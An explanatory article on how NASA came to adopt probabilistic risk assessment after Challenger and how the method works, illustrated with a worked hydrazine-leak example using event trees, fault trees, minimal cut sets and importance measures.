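# Probabilistic risk assessment at NASA

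## What is probabilistic risk assessment, and how did NASA come to use it?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how a complex system could fail, how likely each failure is and what harm would follow. NASA engineers apply it to crewed spacecraft, the International Space Station and robotic missions that carry nuclear material. An analyst lists the chains of events that could lead from a first fault to a bad outcome, gives each step a probability, and adds up the probabilities of the chains. The result is usually a number, such as the chance of losing the crew on one flight, with a range that shows the analysts' uncertainty and a ranking of the faults that contribute most to the risk.

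The method's components came from missile engineering around 1960, and the nuclear power industry combined them into a complete method in the 1970s. NASA had tried something similar early in the Apollo program and given it up. It returned to the idea only after the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### The three questions

The small thrusters on many spacecraft burn hydrazine, a toxic and flammable liquid. Suppose a hydrazine line springs a leak in flight. Two pressure sensors monitor the line, and a controller reads them and closes valves to stop the leak. If the sensors fail to detect the drop in pressure, or a valve sticks open, hydrazine keeps escaping and may reach the electronics that control the spacecraft or the scientific instruments on board. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Boyer, 2017), a presentation from NASA's Johnson Space Center, uses this leak as a first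 example, and it appears often in NASA's teaching material.

An assessment of the leak has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? One possibility is that the line leaks, the sensors miss it and the liquid ruins the flight electronics. The likelihood of that chain is the chance of a leak, multiplied by the chance that the sensors miss a leak when there is one, multiplied by the chance that an undetected leak reaches the electronics. The consequence is a lost spacecraft. Alternatively, the valves may close in time, after only a little hydrazine has escaped, and the damage may be limited to one instrument. Boyer diagrams nine sequences of events that could follow the leak. Three leave everything intact, three lose the mission's science, and three destroy the spacecraft.

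The three questions have a formal counterpart. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that the risk simply is the full list of answers. In their notation,

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a description of the i-th scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is a measure of the damage it does. Each triplet is one answer to the three questions, and the curly brackets mean "the set of". The definition spread well beyond its authors' own consulting work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, adopted it, and NASA's guides and courses build on it.

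*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) later distinguished three forms that "likelihood" in the second question can take. For an event that happens repeatedly, likelihood can mean a frequency, such as the number of occurrences per thousand launches. For a single event, such as one mission to Mars, it means a degree of confidence. For an event that could repeat but has not yet done so often enough to count, the analyst can put a probability curve over the unknown frequency. Kaplan thought this last form the most general and the most useful. It suits NASA because the agency flies few copies of anything.

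### Why a set and not a product

Kaplan and Garrick thought the shorter definition that many engineers learn, risk as probability times consequence, was misleading because the multiplication hides the difference between a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster. Suppose one hypothetical fault does $1 million in damage and occurs on one flight in ten, while another does $1 billion in damage and occurs on one flight in 10,000. Both have a product of $100,000 per flight. Yet over a hundred flights, the first will cost about $10 million, which a program can budget for, while the second will most likely cost nothing but has about a 1% chance of causing a loss that might end the program. A manager would want to know which fault she had, and would probably spend money on them differently.

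With many scenarios, adding up the products gives the expected damage, which is the average over everything that might happen. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to keep the whole distribution. They put the scenarios in order of increasing damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst. If the scenarios exclude one another, the running total at any point is the chance of suffering at least that much damage. Plotted against damage, the totals form a descending staircase, which they smooth into a "risk curve". In the example above, the two faults would have different curves but the same average. Kaplan and Garrick consider even a curve insufficient because nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so their fuller definition uses a family of curves to show the uncertainty.

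The damage also doesn't have to be measured in a single unit. Kaplan gives the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01% that would cause $100,000 in losses, two injuries, environmental problems and embarrassment. Combining these into a single figure would require deciding how many dollars an injury is equivalent to. With the set of triplets, the analyst can postpone that choice or leave it to the decision-maker.

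NASA has taught both definitions side by side. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Siriwardana, 2025), a set of training slides from the agency's Marshall Space Flight Center, gives the three questions on one slide and the equation "Risk = Likelihood x Consequence" on the next. The earlier *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* (Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2002) defines risk by the triplets and treats the expected value as a summary of it. The inconsistency matters little in much of NASA's practice. When every scenario under study ends in the same outcome, such as the death of the crew, the consequence is a constant, so ranking scenarios by the product gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood. The inconsistency matters more when somebody compares unlike outcomes, or compares a well-known small loss with a speculative large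 one.

Another reason to keep the scenarios in the definition is that they show engineers which sensor, valve or procedure to fix. The probability of losing a spacecraft does not identify these by itself. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore count the scenarios among the most important results of an assessment.

### The vocabulary

A **scenario** is a chain of events from a first fault to a final outcome. It makes sense only when compared with what should have happened, so Kaplan advised analysts to first write down the "as planned" scenario, which he labelled S₀, and to treat every other scenario as a departure from it.

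The **initiating event** is the first departure from normal operation, and the system or crew must respond to it. In the example, it is the leak. *Risk Assessment Overview* (Prassinos, Lyver and Bui, 2011) lists the kinds an analyst has to look for: hardware and software failures inside the system, outside events such as earthquakes and wildfires, human mistakes, and deliberate attacks.

A **pivotal event** is a later success, failure or physical effect that determines how the scenario ends. For the leak, pivotal events include whether the sensors detect it, whether the valves close, and whether the liquid reaches the electronics. Some pivotal events make the outcome less severe and others make it worse. Boyer notes on his diagram that their probabilities depend on earlier events. For example, damage to the electronics is less likely if the valves stop the leak at once than if nobody notices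 it.

An **end state** is an outcome that the analyst uses to group scenarios. In the hydrazine case, the end states are a healthy spacecraft, lost science and a lost spacecraft. The analyst chooses them before looking for scenarios, and the choice determines what the study can find. An assessment limited to loss of the spacecraft would miss every scenario in which hydrazine ruined only an instrument.

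For crewed flight, NASA most often reports two end states. **Loss of crew (LOC)** means death or permanently disabling injury of crew members. **Loss of mission (LOM)** means failure to achieve the mission's main aims. Loss of mission can occur without loss of crew. In 1970, an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon, and the three astronauts gave up the landing and returned alive.

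When reading NASA's documents, it helps to distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the chance that the danger turns into harm. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone but a much greater risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat than to a passenger on a liner. Hydrazine is likewise a hazard on any spacecraft that carries it, and the sensors and valves are there to keep the risk down.

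### Missiles, Apollo and the turn away from numbers

According to Boyer, engineers at Boeing and Bell Labs developed the fault tree in the late 1950s and early 1960s to judge the safety of launch systems for nuclear weapons. A fault tree is a logic diagram that starts from one unwanted event, such as an unintended launch, and traces it through its possible causes to the failures of single components. Aerospace engineers therefore had one of the central tools of PRA before anyone else, and Stamatelatos and colleagues write that one would have expected NASA to become the first leader in the field.

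Their guide, which NASA's safety office commissioned, offers a story about why NASA did not use quantitative risk analysis earlier. "Legend has it", they write, that early in the Apollo project somebody asked for the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back safely. A calculation "of some sort" gave a very low chance of success, and the disappointment put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after Challenger. They don't give the figure or cite a document for it. The second edition of the guide (NASA, 2011) drops the word "legend", presents the discouraging estimates as fact, and describes the values as both low and "suspect".

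*Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001), which draws on an earlier history by Joseph Fragola, gives the better explanation of what went wrong. Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that at the start of Apollo, NASA accepted that risk analysis could help it choose between mission features and check the results against safety benchmarks. But the analysts dealt with their uncertainty by using pessimistic failure rates for each subsystem when they should have used average ones. Each pessimistic rate can look prudent on its own, but together they can make the estimate for the whole vehicle useless. For example, if a vehicle has 100 subsystems that must all work, and each has a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the vehicle succeeds about 99% of the time. If a cautious analyst enters 1 in 200 for each subsystem, the calculated chance of success falls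 to about 61%.

On this reading, the Apollo estimates failed because of the analysts' inputs, and a proper treatment of uncertainty would have helped. Paté-Cornell and Dillon add that the methods were then in their infancy and the necessary software did not exist. They also describe a conflict with engineering habits that would have hindered PRA whatever the first numbers had been. Engineers were used to safety factors, for instance designing a part to carry twice the load they expected. A safety factor lowers the risk but does not give a probability of failure, and a factor of two may add much less safety in one system than in another. So the legend probably exaggerates the role of one calculation.

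NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, engineers list the ways each component of a system can fail and work out what each failure would do to the rest of the system. For an isolation valve on the hydrazine line, one entry would be "fails to close on command", and the effect would be that a leak continues. Any failure that could by itself cause the loss of the vehicle or the mission, and that the designers cannot remove, goes on a Critical Items List. NASA rated a Shuttle item Criticality 1 if its failure alone was enough to lose the vehicle and crew, and Criticality 1R if it had one backup that could prevent that loss.

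An FMEA can show designers what to change, and NASA still required one for all its safety-related projects in 2002. But it treats failures one at a time, and some of the worst accidents begin with several faults that are each common and nearly harmless. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider these combinations often more dangerous than a single dramatic failure. The criticality level also describes how bad a failure would be but not how probable it is. A Criticality 1 part that almost never fails may threaten a vehicle less than a group of parts that have backups but fail often, especially if they tend to fail together.

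Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that a few years after the Apollo disappointment, people at NASA still often quoted failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million per flight, for subsystems and even for entire missions. These figures were more optimistic than the earlier calculation and had little to justify them.

### WASH-1400 and the nuclear industry

The nuclear industry meanwhile adopted the method, in the words of Stamatelatos and colleagues, "almost as a last resort in defense of its very existence". The result was the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, usually known in the field by its report number, WASH-1400. According to Boyer, it is generally regarded as the first modern PRA. The study estimated how often accidents at nuclear power plants would occur and how many people they would kill.

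A chart in its executive summary caused much of the argument that followed. The chart compared the frequency of deadly nuclear accidents with that of other human-caused disasters, such as fires and air crashes. For accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, Stamatelatos and colleagues read off about one per million reactor-years for nuclear power, and about eight per hundred years for all human-caused events together. The comparison made nuclear power look very safe, and critics attacked it as distorted. The chart presented both figures as equally reliable, but the figure for ordinary disasters rested on a long record of actual deaths, while the nuclear figure came from a model that relied on many judgments and could have been wrong by a factor of ten, a hundred or more.

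The criticism concerns how the study presented its results and does not settle whether the nuclear estimate was too low. It did show that readers will mistake a calculated frequency for a measured one if it is given without its uncertainty. NASA's guide uses the episode as its example of what can go wrong in communicating risk.

Other critics raised a more fundamental objection. In Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so however careful the work, the danger lies in what nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept that any analysis is incomplete but reject the conclusion that society should therefore not build reactors, since an assessment of any alternative would have the same gap. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the gap is surely smaller for a technology with a long operating record, where more of the surprises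 have already happened.

Their other, more useful reply is to add one more entry to the list, scenario N+1, which covers everything not otherwise included, and to give it a probability like any other. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence about that probability, because they know that no such scenario has happened yet. If one had, it would be on the list. This evidence is stronger the longer the system has been running, so it may be strong for a reactor design with decades of service but is almost worthless for a spacecraft on its first flight.

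WASH-1400 went unused until 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Boyer, specialists who went back to the study found insights into the accident that they could not easily have got by other means. US nuclear plants then generally adopted PRA, and by the time NASA needed a method, it could borrow a mature one, with data, software and trained people.

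### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, on the program's 25th flight, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a solid rocket booster.

Analysts had done a few small quantitative studies of the Shuttle before the accident. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, there was little flight data, and NASA instructed the analysts to treat the opinions of its own experts as data too. Those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight, without a formal analysis of the booster. From such inputs, the studies estimated the probability of losing the vehicle and crew at one in several thousand per flight.

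The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential panel that investigated the accident, and wrote a separate appendix to its report on the Shuttle's reliability. When he asked people at NASA for the probability of losing a Shuttle, their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers tended to give higher estimates than managers. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for some 300 years and expect to lose only one. A thousandfold disagreement within one organisation suggests that the low figure did not come from analysis. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite later work by Kaplan in which a statistical updating procedure, applied to the Shuttle's near misses before 1986, could already have indicated a much higher probability of failure.

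NASA first responded by doing its existing analysis more thoroughly. The agency and its contractors reviewed all the Shuttle's FMEAs, and the Critical Items List grew from 2,369 entries to 4,686. NASA could not fix everything on the longer list, and nothing in the method showed which few dozen items carried most of the danger. In October 1986 the House Committee on Science and Technology likewise wrote in its report on the accident that, without some way to estimate the probability that parts of the Shuttle would fail, it was unclear how NASA could concentrate on the most critical ones.

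The strongest call for NASA to use PRA came in January 1988 from a National Research Council committee led by Alton Slay, a retired Air Force general. The Slay Committee recommended that NASA apply PRA to the Shuttle as soon as possible and build databases from failures, anomalies, flights and tests to support it. The committee found that earlier estimates of Shuttle risk rested almost entirely on subjective judgment, even though NASA had engineering analyses and test results it could have used.

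The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to the committee's report, described what such a program would involve at NASA. It adopts the set of triplets as its definition of risk and asks the reader to imagine looking back on many thousands of Shuttle launches and counting the fraction in which the vehicle was lost. Nobody knows that fraction, but the evidence makes some values more credible than others, and a probability curve can show by how much. The appendix also distinguishes "psychological" confidence, an organisation's belief in its own competence, from "engineering" confidence, which has to rest on evidence about the system. It says that NASA had done very well at building the first kind, but that Congress and the public were unlikely to find it enough after Challenger. It proposes keeping FMEA and feeding its results into the risk model, where the important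 items could be identified numerically.

### From trials to a standard method

Many people at NASA remained unpersuaded. A complete PRA was expensive, and some argued that the money would be better spent on strengthening the vehicle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon answer that NASA would first have to know which part to strengthen. Other sceptics distrusted the statistics. When a system has flown only a few times, analysts have to combine scarce data with expert judgment, and engineers who wanted measured failure rates thought this too subjective to support decisions. Their objection had some merit, since expert judgment had recently produced poor estimates for the boosters, but it became less persuasive as it grew clear that they would never have as many measured rates as they wanted for new spacecraft.

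NASA therefore began with trials, mostly by outside contractors. Two proof-of-concept studies tested whether PRA would find anything that FMEA and the agency's hazard analyses had missed. One examined the auxiliary power units, which drive the Shuttle's hydraulics, and the other examined the pressurization of the main propulsion system. They found several important failure scenarios that the earlier analyses had not. A small number of critical items accounted for most of the risk, while items that the Critical Items List ranked below Criticality 1 could contribute as much as 30% of it. The power-unit study also found that, contrary to a common assumption, backups can add risk. The units run on hydrazine, so each spare unit that protects against a mechanical failure also adds another place where hydrazine can leak and burn.

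Outside pressure also helped bring PRA to NASA. The agency had to pay for an independent PRA of the Shuttle's ascent to get approval to launch the Galileo probe to Jupiter, which carried plutonium. In 1995 NASA funded the first attempt to assess a whole Shuttle mission, following an approach that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had developed for reactors. After that study, managers decided to use PRA as one basis for Shuttle safety decisions.

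On July 29, 1996, NASA's Administrator, Daniel Goldin, ordered the safety office at headquarters to develop a PRA tool for judging Shuttle upgrades. He was unhappy that since his arrival in 1992 the agency had spent billions of dollars on upgrades without knowing how much safer they would make the vehicle. He also wanted NASA's own staff to do the analysis, because consultants had done the earlier studies. The tool, called the Quantitative Risk Assessment System (QRAS), developed slowly. Paté-Cornell and Dillon found that the version in use around 2000 could not build fault trees and did not properly handle failures with a common cause or events from outside the vehicle, so analysts had to do part of the work in other software.

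In 2000 NASA began a serious effort to build its own expertise. It hired specialists, trained managers and analysts, and brought in SAPHIRE, a program that the Idaho National Laboratory had written for the nuclear regulator. The procedures guide of August 2002 was part of this effort. Stamatelatos, at NASA headquarters, led the group of university and industry consultants who wrote it. They said that no comprehensive reference for aerospace PRA yet existed. They insisted on in-house experts because even a good study by outsiders does not guarantee a good decision, and somebody inside the agency has to understand the result and explain it to the managers who will act on it.

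The guide reproduces a draft rule on which projects needed an assessment and how thorough it had to be. Human spaceflight, nuclear payloads and a mission to bring samples back from Mars required the full method, while most Earth and space science missions needed only a limited or simplified version. A formal NASA requirement on PRA took effect in July 2004. It covered programs that deliver spacecraft, aircraft, ground systems and operations, but not research and training projects.

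The second edition of the guide was published in December 2011. By then NASA had set probabilistic safety requirements for vehicles that would carry crews to the space station, and it intended to do the same for any new human spaceflight system it bought. The new edition added a chapter on modelling launch aborts, the emergency escapes that can let a crew survive the loss of its rocket. It also updated the treatment of human error and rewrote the chapter on software. The 2002 edition had recommended no methods for either subject, on the grounds that the available ones were too immature for aerospace use, but had described some popular ones in the hope that a later edition could do better. In 2011 NASA still considered software risk too unsettled for more than a few recommendations.

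## How are accident scenarios found, and how do they add up to one number?

Analysts build a risk model in much the same order every time. They learn how the system works and what counts as success, look for initiating events, trace what could follow each one, break system failures down into component failures, and then multiply and add the probabilities. Stamatelatos and colleagues apply all these steps to the hydrazine leak in their 2002 guide, and the 2011 second edition kept the example. The spacecraft is simplified and its probabilities are only illustrative, but the model is small enough to check every number by hand.

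In practice, analysts return to earlier steps after seeing the results of later ones. A first rough calculation may show that one probability matters a great deal and needs better data, or that a branch of the model is too unlikely to deserve more work. Boyer tells trainees that "nothing works the first time" and that they should expect troubleshooting.

### Learning the system and defining success

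The spacecraft in the example has two sets of thrusters, and either set can do the job alone. Each set has its own propellant module, a hydrazine tank with two lines running to the thrusters. Each line has a pressure sensor and an isolation valve that normally stays open. The controller can distinguish pressure changes caused by a leak from those caused by normal thruster firing, and it closes both valves if it detects a leak.

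The example covers only one leak in one module. A full assessment might also include, for example, a false alarm that shuts the valves on a healthy module, or escaping hydrazine that pushes the spacecraft into a motion from which it cannot recover.

Analysts learn a system by reading design manuals, blueprints and maintenance logs, and by talking to the engineers and the crew. Early in a design, little may be written down, so the engineers are the main source. Boyer says that a PRA team needs specialists in both the system and PRA, partly because designers usually think about how a system will work, while a PRA describes how it will fail.

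One product of this stage is a dependency matrix, a table that shows which systems need which others. Stamatelatos and colleagues give a sample for the Crew Return Vehicle, a proposed spacecraft that would carry people back through the atmosphere. The sample lists ten systems, and the flight controls depend on three of the others: electrical power, the vehicle management system and the structure. If an analyst multiplied separate failure probabilities for the power supply and the flight controls, she would be treating the two failures as unrelated. Her estimate of the chance that both fail would be much too low, because a power failure also disables the flight controls.

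The team also has to define mission success, because the success criteria determine the end states. A science mission with several instruments, for example, may have three end states: complete success, limited success if some instruments still return data, and failure. The criteria must not overlap, or the analysts could count the same outcome twice.

System success criteria specify how many copies of a component have to work, and for how long. If at least one of three pumps must start on command and run for 20 minutes, the system fails only when each pump either fails to start or stops too soon. The hydrazine module has two sensors and two valves. One working sensor is enough to detect a leak, but both valves have to close to isolate it, so only the sensors back each other up. Working out such criteria can take expensive engineering analysis, and Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that teams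 absorbed in their logic diagrams may skimp on it.

### Looking for initiating events

The guide recommends finding initiating events with a **master logic diagram**. An analyst starts with the unwanted outcome at the top. The next level lists the functions whose loss could cause it, and the levels below list the systems that perform each function, then the subsystems, and finally the initiating events.

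In the example, the unwanted outcomes are the loss of the spacecraft and the loss of the scientific equipment. Damage to wiring could cause either one, and hydrazine, which could leak from the propellant module, is one of many things that could damage wiring. The model includes the leak for this reason. The loss of thrust is a lesser concern because the spacecraft has another set of thrusters.

The diagram also helps analysts group events that require the same response from the spacecraft and affect everything afterwards in the same way. For instance, a cracked fitting and a bad weld in the same stretch of pipe could share one entry. Without grouping, the analysts would have to draw a new set of scenarios for every possible defect.

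Initiating events, the events that start accident scenarios, are easier to identify for reactors than for spacecraft. When a reactor is running at full power, an initiating event is by definition something that should trigger a shutdown signal, so the designers have already studied such events closely. NASA's analysts often have to search more widely. They also have to consider mild faults as well as dramatic ones. WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, found that some mild and fairly common upsets led to severe accidents more often than rare, violent ones such as the rupture of a very large pipe.

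For a spacecraft without a crew, some analysts start from a single entry point, such as launch, and follow the mission phase by phase instead of listing initiating events. This suits systems that nobody can repair. Stamatelatos and colleagues compare two versions of a component that fails on average once in 1,000 hours. If a maintenance crew can fix it in about 33 hours, the chance that it is working settles at around 97%. Without repair, the chance falls below that level after 33 hours and keeps falling, so the chance that the component works when needed depends on the mission phase. For a ground facility with a repair crew, one diagram of the whole operating life would be too complicated, so analysts assume normal operation and study each disturbance separately.

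### From flowchart to event tree

Once they have an initiating event, the analysts ask what could happen next and usually draw the answer as an **event sequence diagram**, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. They first draw the response the designers intended, then add the backups and crew actions that could still bring the situation under control if that response fails.

The flowchart for the hydrazine leak branches on whether the sensors and controller detect the leak, whether the valves isolate it, whether it damages the electronics that fly the spacecraft, and, if not, whether it damages the scientific equipment. Each route through the flowchart is one scenario. Engineers and astronauts tend to find this format easier to read than the more mathematical ones, and analysts can add the procedures a crew would follow and the instrument readings they would see.

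The analysts then redraw the flowchart as an **event tree**. The initiating event stands at the left, each pivotal event has a column, and the end states are at the right. By convention, the upper branch at each fork means that things go well and the lower branch that they go badly. The nine sequences that can follow the hydrazine leak become nine paths, three for each of these situations:

- The spacecraft detects the leak and isolates it.
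- It detects the leak but does not isolate it.
- It does not detect the leak.

Each situation has one path to each of the three end states. The tree leaves out questions that no longer matter. For example, if the leak has destroyed the flight electronics, the state of the instruments makes no difference.

If the valves fail to isolate the leak, the reason does not affect the damage, so the analysts can merge the columns for detection and isolation. This reduces the tree from nine paths to six without losing any information about the outcome. In a large model, such simplifications save a lot of computing. When a sequence continues into another mission phase, its last branch can lead to another event tree.

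The paths of an event tree exclude one another, so the analysts can add their probabilities. For a single path, Stamatelatos and colleagues write

Λ = λ × Pr(ES | IE)

where Λ is the frequency of the scenario, λ is the frequency of the initiating event, and Pr(ES | IE) is the probability that events then follow that path to its end state, given that the initiating event has happened. In the example, λ is 0.01, or one leak per hundred missions.

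The same diagrams work outside spaceflight. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (Cross and Youngblood, 2018), a draft that drew on NASA's guide, uses them for an oil well in which drilling sets off a "kick", a rush of fluid into the well from the surrounding rock.

### Breaking failures down with fault trees

An event tree has a column for "leak detected" but does not show how detection could fail, so the analysts attach a **fault tree** to that column. Unlike the event tree, which runs forward from a cause, the fault tree starts with a failure at the top and works backward to its possible causes. The top failure is the system not meeting its success criterion.

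Logic gates connect the failure at the top to its causes. The output of an **OR gate** occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and the output of an **AND gate** occurs only if all of them do. Siriwardana teaches adding the inputs' probabilities at an OR gate and multiplying them at an AND gate. Multiplying is right if the inputs are independent, and adding is approximately right if they are rare. A third kind of gate covers systems that can still work after losing some components, such as one that fails when any two of its four pumps fail.

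The example has two fault trees. With "+" for OR and "·" for AND, they are:

leak not detected = C + PP + P1·P2

leak not isolated = U + D·(V1 + V2 + C)

C is a failure of the controller. P1 and P2 are independent failures of the two pressure sensors, and PP is a failure of both from one shared cause. V1 and V2 are failures of the two valves to close. U means the leak is upstream of the valves, between them and the tank, and D means it is downstream. Detection fails if the controller fails, if a shared cause disables both sensors, or if both sensors fail independently. Isolation fails if the leak is upstream. It also fails if the leak is downstream and either the controller, which commands the valves, or one of the valves fails.

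The controller appears in both trees, which is the main reason to go into so much detail. If analysts calculated a probability for each tree and multiplied the two, they would treat the failure to detect a leak and the failure to close the valves as independent, although one broken controller causes both. They avoid this mistake by combining the trees' equations before replacing the component names with numbers.

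Analysts stop breaking a failure down when they reach events for which they have data. Dividing a controller into circuit boards, and the boards into chips, adds nothing if the only failure records are for whole controllers. Analysts often leave out passive parts such as pipes because these fail much less often than parts that move or switch, but they include a passive part if its failure would disable a whole system. NASA covers fault trees in a companion volume, the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

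### The seven cut sets

Analysts combine the event tree with the fault trees to list the combinations of events that would destroy the spacecraft. Each combination is a cut set, and it is a **minimal cut set** if every event in it is necessary. For example, an upstream leak, damage from the leak to the flight electronics, and a broken controller form a cut set but not a minimal one, because the spacecraft would be lost even if the controller worked. Removing the unnecessary events takes only elementary logic, but a large model requires far too much of it to do by hand.

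The hydrazine leak has seven minimal cut sets. In NASA's notation, 1.0E-4 means 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

| What has to happen | Calculation | Probability per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Leak; valves isolate it, but the flight electronics fail anyway | 0.01 × 0.00001 | 1.0E-7 |
| Leak; both sensors fail from a shared cause; damage to flight electronics | 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.1 | 1.0E-7 |
| Leak; controller fails; damage to flight electronics | 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.1 | 1.0E-7 |
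| Leak; both sensors fail independently; damage to flight electronics | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 1.0E-9 |
| Leak upstream of the valves; damage to flight electronics | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1.0E-4 |
| Leak downstream; valve 1 fails to close; damage to flight electronics | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 9.0E-7 |
| Leak downstream; valve 2 fails to close; damage to flight electronics | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 9.0E-7 |
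| **Total** | | **1.02E-4** |

The total is about 1 in 9,800 per mission. The inputs would normally come from failure records, tests and expert judgment. The factor of 0.1 in most rows is the chance that hydrazine the valves do not contain will reach the critical wiring and ruin it. The analysts used this factor instead of modeling much of the physics, including the size and direction of the leak and the orientation of the spacecraft.

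Siriwardana's slides include another small system, with a tank, a pump, two check valves and two parallel lines that each have two ordinary valves. Each ordinary valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, while the pump has a 1 in 100,000 chance. But a pump failure stops the system by itself, while the ordinary valves stop it only if one fails in each line. Four pairs of valves can fail this way, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The pump therefore accounts for about 62% of the total failure probability of 1.61 in 100,000, and the valve pairs for 25%, even though a list of parts sorted by failure probability would put the pump well below the valves.

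### When adding gives the wrong answer

Adding up cut sets is a shortcut. For two events, the exact rule is

Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B)

The last term corrects for double-counting the cases in which both events happen. The **rare-event approximation** leaves this term out. In the hydrazine example, it therefore double-counts the cases in which the controller fails during an upstream leak. The result is 1.0210E-4 instead of the exact total of about 1.0207E-4. This 0.03% error is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

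The approximation errs on the high side, so it won't make a system look safer than the model implies, but it becomes inaccurate when failures are common. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two of its three components to work, each with a failure rate of one per 1,000 hours, running for a month (720 hours) without repair. By the end of the month, each component has a 51% chance of having failed. The system stops if any of the three possible pairs fails, and each pair has a failure probability of about 0.26, so the sum over cut sets is 0.79. The true probability is 0.52. A related shortcut takes a component's failure probability to be its failure rate multiplied by the time, which is reasonable when the product is below about 0.1. Here the product is 0.72, and using both shortcuts together would give the system a failure probability of 1.56, although a probability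 can't exceed 1.

Some PRA programs apply the rare-event approximation automatically. An analyst who doesn't know this may trust the output when it is badly wrong, which is most likely on long missions with parts that can't be repaired.

### The leak that no valve can stop

One row in the table, the leak upstream of the valves, makes up about 98% of the total. In that case the hydrazine escapes before it reaches the valves, so closing them doesn't stop the leak. Even if the sensors, controller and valves all worked perfectly, the risk would fall only from 1.02E-4 to 1.00E-4.

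This scenario would be easy to miss. The designers had installed sensors and valves to deal with leaks, and a reviewer who checked that the isolation system was reliable might well have concluded that leaks were no longer a problem. If the analysts had assumed that the valves could isolate any leak, they would have calculated a probability of about 2.3E-6, or 1 in 430,000, which is too low by a factor of about 44 even if every number in the calculation was right. The analysts would also have had no reason to consider moving the valves or protecting the wiring.

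Stamatelatos and colleagues use the example to argue for systematic methods. In their view, a list of scenarios can in principle be complete at the level of functions, because anyone who knows what counts as success also knows what counts as failure. They are less confident about individual components, where analysts have difficulty being sure they have found every cause.

The argument is sound, but the analyst drawing the diagrams still has to think of the upstream leak herself. If she writes "leak not isolated" at the top of a fault tree and then considers only reasons why a valve might not close, her tree will be neat but will omit that leak. To find it, she has to look at the drawing of the module and ask whether closing the valves would be enough to isolate the leak. The method makes it more likely that somebody will ask, but the team will still miss any scenario that none of them can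 imagine.

### Comparing design changes

If the project decides that 1 in 9,800 is too high, it can reduce the risk from the upstream leak in three ways, because preventing any one event in a cut set prevents the whole cut set. It can make leaks rarer, have fewer of them occur upstream of the valves, or limit the damage when hydrazine escapes. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a piping change that halves the upstream leaks and a wiring change that makes damage ten times less likely. The wiring change might reroute the cables or cover them with a material that hydrazine cannot penetrate.

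They calculate the effect on the upstream-leak scenario alone. The last column below extends the calculation to all seven cut sets.

| Design | Upstream-leak scenario | All seven cut sets |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0E-4 | 1.02E-4 |
| Halve upstream leaks | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5.0E-5 | 5.2E-5 |
| Protect the wiring | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0E-5 | 1.0E-5 |
| Both | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5.0E-6 | 5.3E-6 |

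Protecting the wiring is clearly the better change if the two cost the same. Because the changes act on different factors, their effects multiply, and together they reduce the risk from upstream leaks by a factor of 20. With both in place, the other six cut sets, which hardly mattered before, account for about 6% of the remaining risk.

The details of a change can affect other parts of the model. Engineers could reduce upstream leaks by using fewer fittings between the tank and the valves, which would remove those leaks. Or they could move the valves closer to the tank, which would shorten the upstream pipe but lengthen the downstream one, so some of the leaks would move downstream, where the valves can deal with them. The difference is tiny in this example because the valves are reliable. Rerouting the wiring might matter more if it took the cables past another hazard. Stamatelatos and colleagues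 therefore advise running each proposed change through the whole model, not only through the scenario that prompted it.

### Importance measures

A real assessment may produce too many cut sets for anyone to make sense of. A component may also appear in hundreds of unlikely cut sets but no likely ones, so analysts who read only the top of the list would miss how much it contributes. They therefore calculate **importance measures**, which summarise how much each event matters to the total.

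The **Fussell-Vesely** measure is the share of the risk that comes from cut sets containing a given event. If R₀ is the total risk and R(x = 0) is the risk when event x cannot happen, then

Fussell-Vesely = (R₀ − R(x = 0)) / R₀

**Risk achievement worth** is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event were certain:

Risk achievement worth = R(x = 1) / R₀

Applied to the hydrazine leak, the two measures give very different rankings.

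| Event | Share of risk (Fussell-Vesely) | Total risk if the event were certain | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak occurs | 100% | 1.02E-2 | 100 |
| Hydrazine that is not isolated damages the flight electronics | 99.9% | 1.0E-3 | 10 |
| Leak is upstream of the valves | 98% | 1.0E-3 | 9.8 |
| One particular valve fails to close | 0.9% | 1.0E-3 | 9.8 |
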